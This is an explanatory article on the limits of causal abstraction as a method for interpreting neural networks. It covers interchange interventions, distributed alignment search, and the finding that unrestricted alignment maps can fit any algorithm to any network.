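# Limits and criticisms of causal abstraction in neural network interpretability

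## What causal abstraction claims and how it is tested

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence turned into numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer uses arithmetic to turn the list of numbers it receives into a new list, and the last layer gives the output. The numbers inside a layer are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute all of this exactly, but a person can't tell from a few billion multiplications why the output was "yes". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a shorter description, ideally an algorithm with a handful of named steps that the network can be shown to carry out.

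For most simple tasks, a researcher can easily write down several such algorithms that give the right answers. It is harder to find out which of them, if any, the network uses. Causal abstraction is a mathematical relation meant to settle this. It holds between a detailed system and a simple one when changing a part of the simple system has the same consequences as making the matching change in the detailed one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, list weather patterns, human brains, batteries and epidemics among the things researchers have analysed this way, and they propose the relation as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Neural networks suit it unusually well because an experimenter can read and overwrite any internal value exactly, which nobody can do to a brain or an economy.

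### From reading activations to changing them

Much of the earlier work relied on probes, which are classifiers trained on a layer's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If a probe succeeds, the layer contains that information in some form.

Finding a property with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it, because the later layers may ignore whatever the probe reads. A strong enough probe may also compute the property itself. For example, if a network has to decide whether two objects are the same, a powerful classifier trained on the raw input can learn to answer that before the network has computed anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, note that researchers disagreed for years about how complex a probe should be and never settled the matter. Wu, Geiger and colleagues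 (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, argue more generally that methods which only observe behaviour and activations often give no guarantee of a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes the process the network actually uses.

To address this, experimenters intervene by overwriting part of a layer and observing the output. If some of the layer's activations carry the information "the subject is plural", replacing them with the activations for "singular" should change the verb. If later layers don't use those activations, the output should stay the same.

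### The matching condition

Causal abstraction treats both the network and the proposed high-level algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each computed from others by a stated rule. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and recomputes everything downstream to show what changes. The network's variables are its neurons, and the algorithm's are a few named quantities.

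The standard teaching case is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects, x1 to x4, and the correct output is the truth value of (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). For example, (A, A, B, B) is True because both pairs match, (A, B, C, D) is True because neither does, and (A, B, C, C) is False because only the second pair matches. The natural algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y1), then whether the second pair matches (Y2), and compares the two results.

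To compare this with a network, a researcher needs an alignment. It assigns to each variable of the algorithm some part of the network, together with a function τ that translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm 𝒜 is then an abstraction of the network 𝒩 if, for every input x and every intervention that sets a part I of the network to a value i,

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{A}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

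In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) formulate causal abstraction as a requirement that two procedures give the same result. The first is to intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. The second is to translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it.

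Activations are real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible interventions, and in practice experimenters use a smaller family called interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, and replace part of its internal state with the value that part takes on a second input, the source. They let the computation finish, do the same to the algorithm, and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps for which the outputs match.

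### One swap worked through

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a small network by hand for this task, and it is simple enough to follow with a pencil. The objects are three shapes, each coded as two numbers: pentagon (0.012, −0.301), square (−0.812, 0.456) and triangle (0.682, 0.333). The first hidden layer has eight neurons. Four of them hold the positive and negative parts of the difference between x1 and x2, and so add up to a distance d₁₂ between the two codes. The other four do the same for x3 and x4 and add up to d₃₄. The remaining layers combine the two distances into one number,

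$$s = |d_{12} - d_{34}| - (1-\varepsilon)(d_{12} + d_{34}),$$

where ε is small and positive (0.1 in what follows). If exactly one pair differs, s comes out as ε times a distance, which is above zero, and the output is False. In all other cases s is zero or negative and the output is True. (The printed paper attaches the two labels the other way round, which would make the network wrong on every input. The labels here are the ones under which it solves the task.)

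Let the base be (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). Then d₁₂ is 0, d₃₄ is 1.617, s is 0.16, and the output is correctly False. Let the source be (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). Then d₁₂ is 1.581 and d₃₄ is 0, so s is again 0.16 and the output is False.

The next test swaps Y2. In the algorithm, the base has Y1 = True and Y2 = False, while the source has Y2 = True. Copying the source's Y2 into the base gives True = True, so the predicted output is True. In the network, the four neurons for the second pair hold 1.494, 0.123 and two zeros on the base, and four zeros on the source. Overwriting the base values with the source values brings d₃₄ down to 0, s becomes 0, and the output is True, as the algorithm predicts. Neither input produces True on its own, so the swap cannot have worked by just carrying over the source's answer.

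Swapping Y1 with the same two inputs also produces a match. The algorithm now compares False with False, so it predicts True. The network takes d₁₂ = 1.581 from the source and d₃₄ = 1.617 from the base, which makes s about −2.84 and the output True. Both swaps match, so the IIA is 1.00. The full test uses all 81 inputs that three shapes in four places allow, which gives 6,561 pairings of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two. Code from Geiger and colleagues confirms that every swap matches.

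An alternative hypothesis is that the first four neurons store the first object and the other four store the third, with all comparisons made in the last step. That algorithm also solves the task. Swapping the third object replaces a triangle with a triangle, so the hypothesis predicts that the output stays False, but the network outputs True. Swapping the first object yields (square, pentagon, triangle, square), in which neither pair matches, so the hypothesis correctly predicts True. This wrong hypothesis scores 0.50 on the two swaps because one of its predictions is right by luck. Since there are only two possible outputs, IIA has to be compared with the score expected by chance.

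### Where the variables may sit

In the hand-built network, each variable has its own neurons, an arrangement called constructive abstraction. The neurons divide into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm plus a leftover group that the translation ignores. Each variable's value depends only on its own group, and every intervention on the algorithm must have a counterpart in the network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats constructive abstraction as the central notion, perhaps the paradigmatic one, and as particularly useful for AI models.

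In trained networks, however, one neuron often helps represent several concepts. A two-neuron example from Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper shows how this can make the test fail. The network correctly computes "p and q" for all inputs, coded as 0 and 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees, and it outputs True if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. If p is aligned with the first neuron and q with the second, and the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), swapping in the source's value of p should give True. In the network, the swap changes the first neuron from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves the second at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the output is False. The test fails even though the network represents both p and q, because each is spread across the two neurons.

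Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees before swapping fixes the problem. The new coordinates are then exactly p and q. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the output is True.

Distributed abstraction includes this repair in its definition. An alignment map φ, an invertible function applied within each layer, re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. The variables must then correspond to separate sets of coordinates, whereas constructive abstraction requires separate sets of neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as one block of coordinates per variable plus an extra block for activity that does not affect behaviour.

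Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations. This choice rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations (a single neuron is a special case). If the hypothesis is true, rotations are enough. Geiger and colleagues think it is too restrictive to build into the theory, and point to "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks, which are not linearly accessible. But Sutter and colleagues prove that with no restriction on φ, the abstraction relation becomes trivial under fairly weak assumptions.

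In practice, experimenters loosen the definition once more by using an input-restricted abstraction. They patch in only values that the network computes on some real input, or on a real input after another swap of the same kind. They don't know in advance which activations represent "Y2 = True", but they can get some by running a source input for which Y2 is True. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define the translation the same way. They give the activations that occur on an input the value that the algorithm's variable has on that input, and they leave activations that never occur untranslated. If two inputs produce the same activations but the algorithm's variable has different values on those inputs, the abstraction fails for that alignment.

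Sutter and colleagues say that practitioners typically use this weaker, input-restricted notion. The copied piece comes from a real input, but the patched state is part base and part source, and there may be no input that produces it.

### Learning the alignment map

In the two-neuron network, one can see the right rotation from the weights. In a layer of several thousand neurons, researchers have to search for it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by gradient descent.

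Write h(x) for the layer's activations on input x. Let P₁, …, Pₖ be projections, each of which keeps the coordinates assigned to one variable and sets the rest to zero, and let P₀ keep the coordinates assigned to none. For a base b and sources s₁, …, sₖ, a distributed interchange intervention replaces h(b) with

$$h^{*} = \phi^{-1}\Big(P_0\,\phi\big(h(b)\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_j\,\phi\big(h(s_j)\big)\Big).$$

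So φ re-expresses the base and all the sources, the leftover coordinates stay as the base had them, each variable's coordinates come from its own source, and the inverse map returns the mixture to ordinary activations. The network then finishes its computation from h*. With Zⱼ for the algorithm's variables, DAS chooses φ to minimise

$$\sum_{b,\,s_1,\dots,s_k} \mathrm{CE}\Big(\mathcal{N}\big(b;\ h \leftarrow h^{*}\big),\ \mathcal{A}\big(b;\ Z_1 \leftarrow Z_1(s_1),\dots,Z_k \leftarrow Z_k(s_k)\big)\Big),$$

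where CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the output the algorithm predicts. The network's weights and the algorithm both stay frozen, and only φ changes. In the original method φ is a rotation, and the experimenter picks the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable beforehand. If X is the set of inputs, the score afterwards is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^{k+1}} \sum_{b,\,s_1,\dots,s_k \in X} \mathbf{1}\Big[\hat{\mathcal{N}}\big(b;\ h \leftarrow h^{*}\big) = \mathcal{A}\big(b;\ Z_j \leftarrow Z_j(s_j)\ \text{for all } j\big)\Big],$$

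with 𝒩̂ for the network's most probable output and the bracket counting 1 when the two sides are equal and 0 otherwise.

The training objective uses only the final outputs. Sutter and colleagues point out that DAS mostly leaves out how the translation of the intermediate variables is constructed, and that a low loss counts as sufficient evidence that one exists. Training also optimizes φ for the same quantity that the researcher later reports as evidence, so it matters whether the score comes from fresh inputs. The scores in the 2023 paper are for training data and for the best of three runs. In their later replication, Sutter and colleagues used a held-out test set.

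Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tested DAS on a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality, with random vectors as objects. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment for Y1 and Y2 with an IIA of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned one reached 0.73. The best score fell to 0.67 in the second layer and was near chance in the third. An algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object scored between 0.49 and 0.55 throughout. The researchers then tried to split the subspace for Y1 into parts for the objects it compares, but scored 0.51 at best. They take this to mean that the network represents the relation itself.

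The same check gave the opposite result on a language task. The model was BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that aligned perfectly (an IIA of 1.00) with a variable recording whether the first word entails the second. But that subspace split, with an IIA of up to 0.98, into one part for each word's identity, so it stored the two words rather than a representation of entailment. A variable can therefore have an IIA of 1.00 even when the network stores finer-grained information there, from which later layers can still compute the variable's value.

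### From philosophy of causation to a language model

The definitions are older than their use on neural networks. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined constructive abstraction in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), a general work on causal models at different levels of detail. They noted the connection with explainable AI, where the problem is often that the available causal model is too complicated for anyone to understand. Because exact matches are rare, they developed a graded version with Frederick Eberhardt in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019). Their measure takes the largest disagreement over all interventions, which is stricter than the average used in IIA.

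*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts, applied constructive abstraction to neural networks and used interchange interventions as the test. The search for alignments was still brute-force and limited to sets of neurons, and DAS removed both limits two years later. The order of work stayed the same. Researchers first write down the algorithm and then look for a place in the network where it fits, an approach that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) labels "what-then-where".

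In the same year, Wu and colleagues applied the method to the large language model Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. The prompt asked Alpaca to answer yes if a given price lay between two bounds and no otherwise, and it was correct 85 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues used a variant called Boundless DAS, which learns the number of coordinates per variable along with the rotation. They tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly.

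| Algorithm | What its intermediate variables hold | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA with a learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | whether the price is above the lower bound | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and Right Boundary | the same, and whether it is below the upper bound | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Mid-point Distance | the mid-point of the range | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket Identity | the range itself | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

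Over the random rotations, the two boundary algorithms gain 0.36 or more and the other two gain 0.10 to 0.12, a wider gap than the last column suggests. The two boundary algorithms are hardly competing explanations, since the first is a coarser version of the second. The alignments also carried over to new conditions. One learned on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 0.95 on the range from 2.51 to 5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", left the score at 0.83, compared with 0.84 for Alpaca's own accuracy.

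At the prompting of reviewers, Wu and colleagues also ran Boundless DAS on a LLaMA with random weights, which cannot do the task. Scores ranged from 0 to 69 per cent, while always giving the most frequent answer would score 66. They even found a subspace that shifted the output towards "dog" and "give". These results all fell to 0 per cent under the same changes of condition that the Alpaca alignments had survived. The transfer tests are therefore stronger evidence for the Alpaca alignments than the headline IIA, which would be much less convincing without them.

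They claim only that an IIA of 100 per cent would identify a correct causal structure in the network, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". A low score proves little, because the network may encode the variables non-linearly, in which case a rotation cannot isolate them, or the researchers may not have thought of the right algorithm.

Indirect object identification (IOI) is another language task used throughout the later debate. A typical input is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm Sutter and colleagues test has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The example is ABBA, so the output is the first name. Replacing the variable's value with the one from a source sentence in which the first person does the giving (ABAB) should change the answer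 to "Kristi".

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues widened the claim again in their general theory of 2025. A distributed swap changes a few directions that run through many neurons and leaves the rest of each neuron's value to the base. Because it doesn't fix any one neuron to a constant, the older definition of an intervention did not cover it. They therefore define interventions that transform a neuron's rule rather than replace it. They then present many techniques as special cases of causal abstraction, including activation patching, causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders and steering. If they are right, objections to causal abstraction may matter well outside DAS. The core test has hardly changed. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) still use the same matching condition and score, though they add that the score reveals little about where a hypothesis holds.

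### What the verdict depends on

Researchers make a series of choices when they conclude from a set of swaps that a network implements a particular algorithm, and critics have raised objections to each.

- The map. Somebody decides which functions φ may be, and a more flexible φ fits more algorithms.
- The swap itself, meaning the layer and the subspace that the experimenter overwrites. The outputs can come out right even if the network does not normally use that subspace.
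- The patched state, which mixes two inputs and may be unlike anything the network reaches when nobody interferes.
- The inputs that serve as bases and sources. Alpaca's price ranges were between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide, because outside those limits the model made errors.
- The score, an average over swaps that compares final outputs only.
- The inference from a high score to a claim about what the network computes, when other algorithms, including ones that nobody has written down, might have scored as well.

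## Unrestricted alignment maps fit any algorithm to any network

Experimenters usually restrict the alignment map φ to rotations, but the definition of distributed abstraction only requires φ to be invertible. Sutter and colleagues' main theorem, from 2025, is that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, provided the network meets a few mild conditions. If that is right, a researcher who finds that the relation holds learns nothing about how the network works, because it would also hold for a false algorithm.

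### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about input-restricted abstraction, the version in practical use, and it has five assumptions.

1. The possible inputs are countable, so one could put them in a numbered list, even an endless one. Text strings and digital images qualify.
2. No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes that answer the outright winner.
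4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with one neuron for each variable and at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption is the easiest to doubt, since many networks set negative values to zero, which could give two different inputs the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, gives different inputs different activations with probability one when its weights are random and its arithmetic is exact. The proof doesn't extend to trained transformers. For a small trained network, they checked 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs with the same activations.

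The other assumptions can also fail. A language model's last layer may be too narrow for every word in its vocabulary to be the top prediction, although Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice. Networks that take arbitrary real numbers, including the hierarchical equality network in their own experiments, have uncountably many possible inputs. Still, the assumptions are weak, and none of them concerns how the network gets from input to output.

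### How the proof builds the map

The proof constructs φ explicitly, and the two-neuron network from the previous section is small enough to show how. The network computes "p and q" by rotating the two bits and checking whether the hidden values add up to more than 1.8. A false hypothesis is that it first computes a variable Z, which records whether the bits differ, and then outputs True if they don't differ and p is 1. This algorithm gives the right answer on all four inputs, but the network's hidden layer doesn't compare the bits.

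The table gives each input's hidden state and a tag that the construction uses below. The last four columns give the algorithm's prediction when Z comes from the source and p from the base.

| Base (p, q) | Hidden state | Tag | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | False | False | False | False |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 2 | False | False | False | False |
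| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | 3 | True | False | False | True |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 4 | True | False | False | True |

No rotation can reproduce the last row. After a swap under a rotation, the network adds a term from the base to a term from the source and compares the sum with 1.8. The source's term is linear in its bits, so the sums for sources (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the sums for (0, 1) and (1, 0). If the first two sums both exceed 1.8, at least one of the other two does as well, and the network outputs True where the algorithm predicts False.

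An unrestricted φ avoids this problem. It can send the hidden state with tag t to the point (t, t), where the first coordinate stands for Z and the second is left over. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input. A swap takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base, which gives the point (source tag, base tag). If the two inputs differ, φ has not yet assigned a hidden state to that point, so whoever builds the map is free to choose one. Because the point identifies both inputs, they can look up the algorithm's prediction for that swap and choose a hidden state that makes the network output it.

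There are twelve such mixed points. Three must produce the output True and can have the hidden states (5, 5), (6, 6) and (7, 7), whose sums are well above 1.8. The other nine must produce False and can have (−1, −1), (−2, −2) and so on down to (−9, −9). φ is invertible on the whole plane if it swaps these sixteen hidden states (four natural, twelve chosen) with the sixteen points made of two tags and leaves every other point fixed.

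With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, the map turns their hidden states into (3, 3) and (1, 1). The swap produces (1, 3), and the inverse map turns that into (5, 5). The sum is 10 and the network outputs True. The algorithm makes the same prediction, because the source's bits don't differ and the base has p = 1. All sixteen pairings match, so the IIA is 1.00 for an algorithm that the network doesn't run.

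In their general proof, Sutter and colleagues do the same with infinite lists. They give every reachable hidden state a different number in each coordinate, which is possible because the states are countable and the real numbers are not. Any mixture then still encodes enough to work out the algorithm's answer. By the third assumption and the continuity of the network, the hidden states that produce a given answer fill a region, so an unused state is always available for the next mixture. For an algorithm whose steps fall in several layers, they repeat this layer by layer, and the spare coordinates carry the earlier values forward. The fifth assumption covers runs without a swap, where φ and its inverse cancel out and the network must produce the right answer by itself.

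To fit a different algorithm, one would keep the tags and change the hidden states assigned to the mixtures. In the example, the coordinate labelled Z holds the identity of the entire input and could equally be labelled as any other variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is represented.

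The construction places the patched states among states that no input produces, but they can be too close to states that inputs do produce for distance alone to reveal such a map. When the network clearly outputs "True" for some input, it also outputs "True" from every state close enough to that input's state, and even a tiny neighbourhood has room for all the mixtures that need this answer.

The construction is in effect a lookup table with one entry for every combination of a base and its sources, so it grows quickly. Four inputs and one variable need 16 entries, while the 81 inputs and two variables of the hand-built equality network would need 531,441.

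### Learned maps on small networks

Nobody would build such a table by hand for a real network, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds maps that do the same job. They compared three kinds of map. With the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are, a greedy search picks which neurons stand for which variable. The linear map is what DAS normally uses. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network (RevNet), a neural network whose input can always be computed from its output. Making it deeper or wider makes φ more flexible.

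Their main test case was hierarchical equality, with each object made of four random numbers. A network with three layers of 16 neurons solved the task with over 99 per cent accuracy. They trained each map on 1,280,000 interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones. One algorithm computes both equalities and then compares them. A second computes only the left equality as a separate step, and a third copies the first object and does the remaining computation at the end.

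The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the first two algorithms aligned well in the early layers and much less well in the third, the same pattern that Geiger and colleagues had found in 2023. With a ten-layer RevNet, both algorithms scored close to 1.00 in every layer. The linear results alone would suggest that the network computes the equalities early and no longer holds them by the third layer, but that conclusion depends on the choice of φ.

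Sutter and colleagues then applied the most flexible maps to a network with random weights, which had not learned the task. The IIA for the two-equalities algorithm in the first layer was above 80 per cent, on a task with two possible answers. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached similar accuracy.

A high score under a RevNet doesn't by itself prove that the score is wrong, because a trained network might really hold the variables in a non-linear form. A second task deals with this better, since Sutter and colleagues decided beforehand which algorithm the network should use. The input is six objects, and the answer is True if

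$$(x_1 = x_2 \wedge x_3 = x_4) \vee (x_3 = x_4 \wedge x_5 = x_6).$$

One algorithm, And-Or-And, computes the two bracketed conditions and joins them with "or". Another, And-Or, computes whether x3 = x4 and whether at least one of the other two pairs matches, then joins the results with "and". By the distributive law of logic, the two algorithms always give the same answer.

Sutter and colleagues trained a network to hold the And-Or-And variables in its second layer by swapping activations during training and adjusting the weights until the outputs agreed with that algorithm. With identity and linear maps, And-Or-And fitted perfectly from the second layer on, while And-Or scored only about 0.75, so these maps were enough to tell which algorithm the network had been trained on. In a second network, trained on And-Or, the same maps gave a perfect fit for And-Or and about 0.65 for And-Or-And.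 With a RevNet as the map, the gap almost vanished in the first network and disappeared in the second, where both algorithms scored 1.00.

Although a network trained to hold one set of variables could conceivably hold the other set too, the linear maps did show a difference between the networks, and the flexible map erased it. This seems to me the most damaging experiment in the paper for anyone who wants to use causal abstraction to choose between explanations.

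The third algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first object, was an exception. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent under every kind of map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold. The RevNet reached no more than 55 per cent even on the 1,280,000 interventions it was trained on, but when it had only 1,000 to fit, it passed 99 per cent on them. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the RevNet being too small for the table it would have needed.

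They also measured the distances between the network's hidden states. In the third layer, the closest pair of inputs with different equality values was about 45 times as far apart as the closest pair with the same values. For the raw inputs, the ratio was about two. The trained network had therefore moved inputs that differ only in their objects closer together, which makes it hard for φ to recover the first object. In the first half of training, when these inputs were less compressed, the copying algorithm reached some alignment, with the most in the third layer. A non-linear map of limited size is still somewhat informative, because it fitted the two algorithms built on equalities but failed on the one whose variable the network had made hard to recover.

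### Language models that cannot do the task

For indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. They used the algorithm with a single variable for the order of the names (ABAB or ABBA) and swapped half the coordinates of the middle layer. They counted only the two names in the sentence as possible outputs, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

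Only the 160- and 410-million-parameter models learn this task. Yet Sutter and colleagues report that models of all four sizes aligned perfectly with the algorithm (100 per cent IIA) when their weights were random. The two smaller models could also be aligned after full training, but less well than with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models saturate late in training and their activations become concentrated in a few directions, so φ can extract less from them. If so, IIA partly measures how easily φ can recover the input, and training can make that harder.

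Training checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter model show how much the result depends on φ. The model starts to get the task right at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave a nearly perfect IIA at every step, including step zero. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well, with a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only for the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

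These maps weren't always easy to find. For the random 31-million-parameter model, the map's training loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then suddenly dropped. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five separately trained copies of the largest model, they found no good alignment for one copy, even though it had learned the task. They attribute this to the map's training, which they had not tuned extensively.

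The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it does not cover the results on incapable models. The small example shows why those models can still score highly. If the two-neuron network had a threshold of 1.0 instead of 1.8, it would wrongly output True for (1, 0), one of its four inputs. The same φ would still produce the predicted output for all twelve mixed pairs, because (5, 5) is above the new threshold and (−1, −1) is below it. Only the pairing of (1, 0) with itself would fail, so the IIA would be 15 out of 16, or 0.94, for a network that is right 75 per cent of the time. As the number of inputs grows, the share of pairs that match an input with itself approaches zero.

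The definition of causal abstraction requires the algorithm and the network to agree on ordinary inputs as well as under intervention, so a random Pythia model that can't do the task doesn't satisfy it. Such a model can still score well on IIA, which counts only the patched runs. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA would identify these models, and Sutter and colleagues do plot both. It would not help with the And-Or networks, which solve their task almost perfectly.

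### Memorising the answers or computing them

The theorem proves only that a suitable φ exists. It doesn't show whether gradient descent can find that φ from a limited sample, or whether a φ fitted to one set of inputs would work on others. The table in the small example fails when the bits are slightly noisy. With (0.99, 0) as the base and (0, 0.01) as the source, φ leaves both hidden states unchanged, so the swap only replaces the first neuron. The sum comes to 0.34 and the network outputs False, but the algorithm's prediction is True when the bits are treated as 1 and 0. Sutter and colleagues describe the proof's map as an extreme form of overfitting.

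Overfitting does not explain the experimental results, because the reported scores come from interventions that the maps had not trained on. In hierarchical equality the objects are random vectors, so a map that had only memorised its training swaps should do no better than chance on new ones. The RevNet map scored above 80 per cent on a random network. Most likely, the RevNet learned to do the task itself, which was also the problem with strong probes. It can compute from the activations whether two objects are equal and store the result in the coordinates for the variable. After a swap, it can turn the mixed coordinates back into a state from which the later layers happen to produce the right answer. The random network would then supply only a scrambled copy of the input and a way of producing either output.

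The language experiment looks different once the test becomes harder. In the main version, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test data, but the names did. Sutter and colleagues repeated it on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely separate sets of names. For the random model, they could no longer find an alignment that worked on the test names, even with complex maps. For the trained model, the RevNet still aligned perfectly and the linear map reasonably well. (The body of the paper mentions only that the map "fails to generalise". The appendix makes clear that this happened with the random model alone.)

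As in the transfer tests that Wu and colleagues ran on Alpaca, changing the inputs distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't, when the original score could not. The non-linear map that transferred to new names also deserves more weight than the theorem alone would suggest.

It is less clear whether such a change would also separate two algorithms in the same capable network. The And-Or maps were tested on new inputs, but these came from the same distribution as the training inputs, and both algorithms passed. A map that has learned a general rule for computing the wrong algorithm's variables could in principle transfer as well as one that has found the right variables. Generalisation therefore rules out the lookup table, but it may not rule out a φ that computes the algorithm's variables itself instead of finding them in the network.

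### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If φ is restricted to linear maps, the test can reject false algorithms, but it can also miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly. If φ is unrestricted, the test finds every variable, whether or not the network uses it. Between these extremes, more complex maps are more accurate, and nobody has a principled way to choose how complex a map to allow.

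Restricting alignment maps to linear ones would be harmless if networks always encoded information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several findings against this, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. The circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. The "onion" representations in recurrent networks are a clearer case of information that linear maps miss.

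In the Pythia results, linear maps followed the model's real ability much more closely than RevNets did. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the model therefore encodes the order of the names linearly, but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task too. They recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps if there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding and otherwise making some trade-off between the accuracy of φ and its complexity.

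Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, approach the problem from the philosophy of computation, where critics argued long ago that almost any physical system counts as running almost any program if the mapping is loose enough. They accept that any invertible re-description of a causal model preserves all its facts about interventions. In one of their examples, a circuit for the equality task has a second internal variable that already holds the final answer, and the output just copies it. Combining that variable with the result for the first pair recovers the result for the second pair, and in the new variables the circuit is the standard one, which compares the results for the two pairs. Both descriptions are correct about every intervention they cover, but they place the comparison at different steps.

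Geiger and colleagues think the theory has to specify which mappings are admissible, so they don't defend unrestricted maps. They warn that lax constraints may allow too many claims about what a system represents, and they think the most productive way to study the question is through generalisation and prediction. That fits the experiment with separate names, but it means giving up the idea that a perfect match on a fixed set of interventions is enough.

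On this reading, the theorem defeats the version of the method that allows any φ and treats a high IIA as conclusive, but not tests with restricted maps, such as the linear maps that distinguished the two And-Or networks. However, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that even rotations and other linear maps can fit variables that the network doesn't use.

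## Ways of restricting the alignment map

An unrestricted alignment map φ can fit any algorithm, so researchers have to rule out some maps and justify their choice. Allowing only linear maps would be justified if networks encode information linearly, which experiments would have to test.

### Linear maps and the evidence for linear encoding

The linear representation hypothesis has a weak version, that networks encode some concepts in linear subspaces, and a strong version, that they encode all concepts that way. The weak version has ample support, including the Alpaca alignments that survived a change of prompt. But only the strong version would let a researcher conclude from a failed linear search that the network doesn't encode the variable.

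*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to the strong version. The researchers trained gated recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. Such a network reads one symbol at a time and keeps what it needs in a single list of numbers, the state. All the networks, with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers, learned the task. The researchers then used a variant of DAS to look for a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence, and afterwards for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The table gives the share of interventions after which the network produced the predicted sequence.

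| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one symbol | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, pairs of symbols | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Onion", one symbol | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The last row came from looking at the networks' gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the state. In the small networks the gates closed gradually, so each symbol entered at a smaller scale than the one before. The number 372 stores three digits along a single line in much the same way. No rotation separates the tens digit from the others, but adding (5 − 7) × 10 changes it from 7 to 5. To replace symbol A with symbol B at position j, Csordás and colleagues likewise changed the state h to

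$$h' = h + s_j\,(e_B - e_A),$$

where each symbol has a learned vector e and each position a learned scale s.

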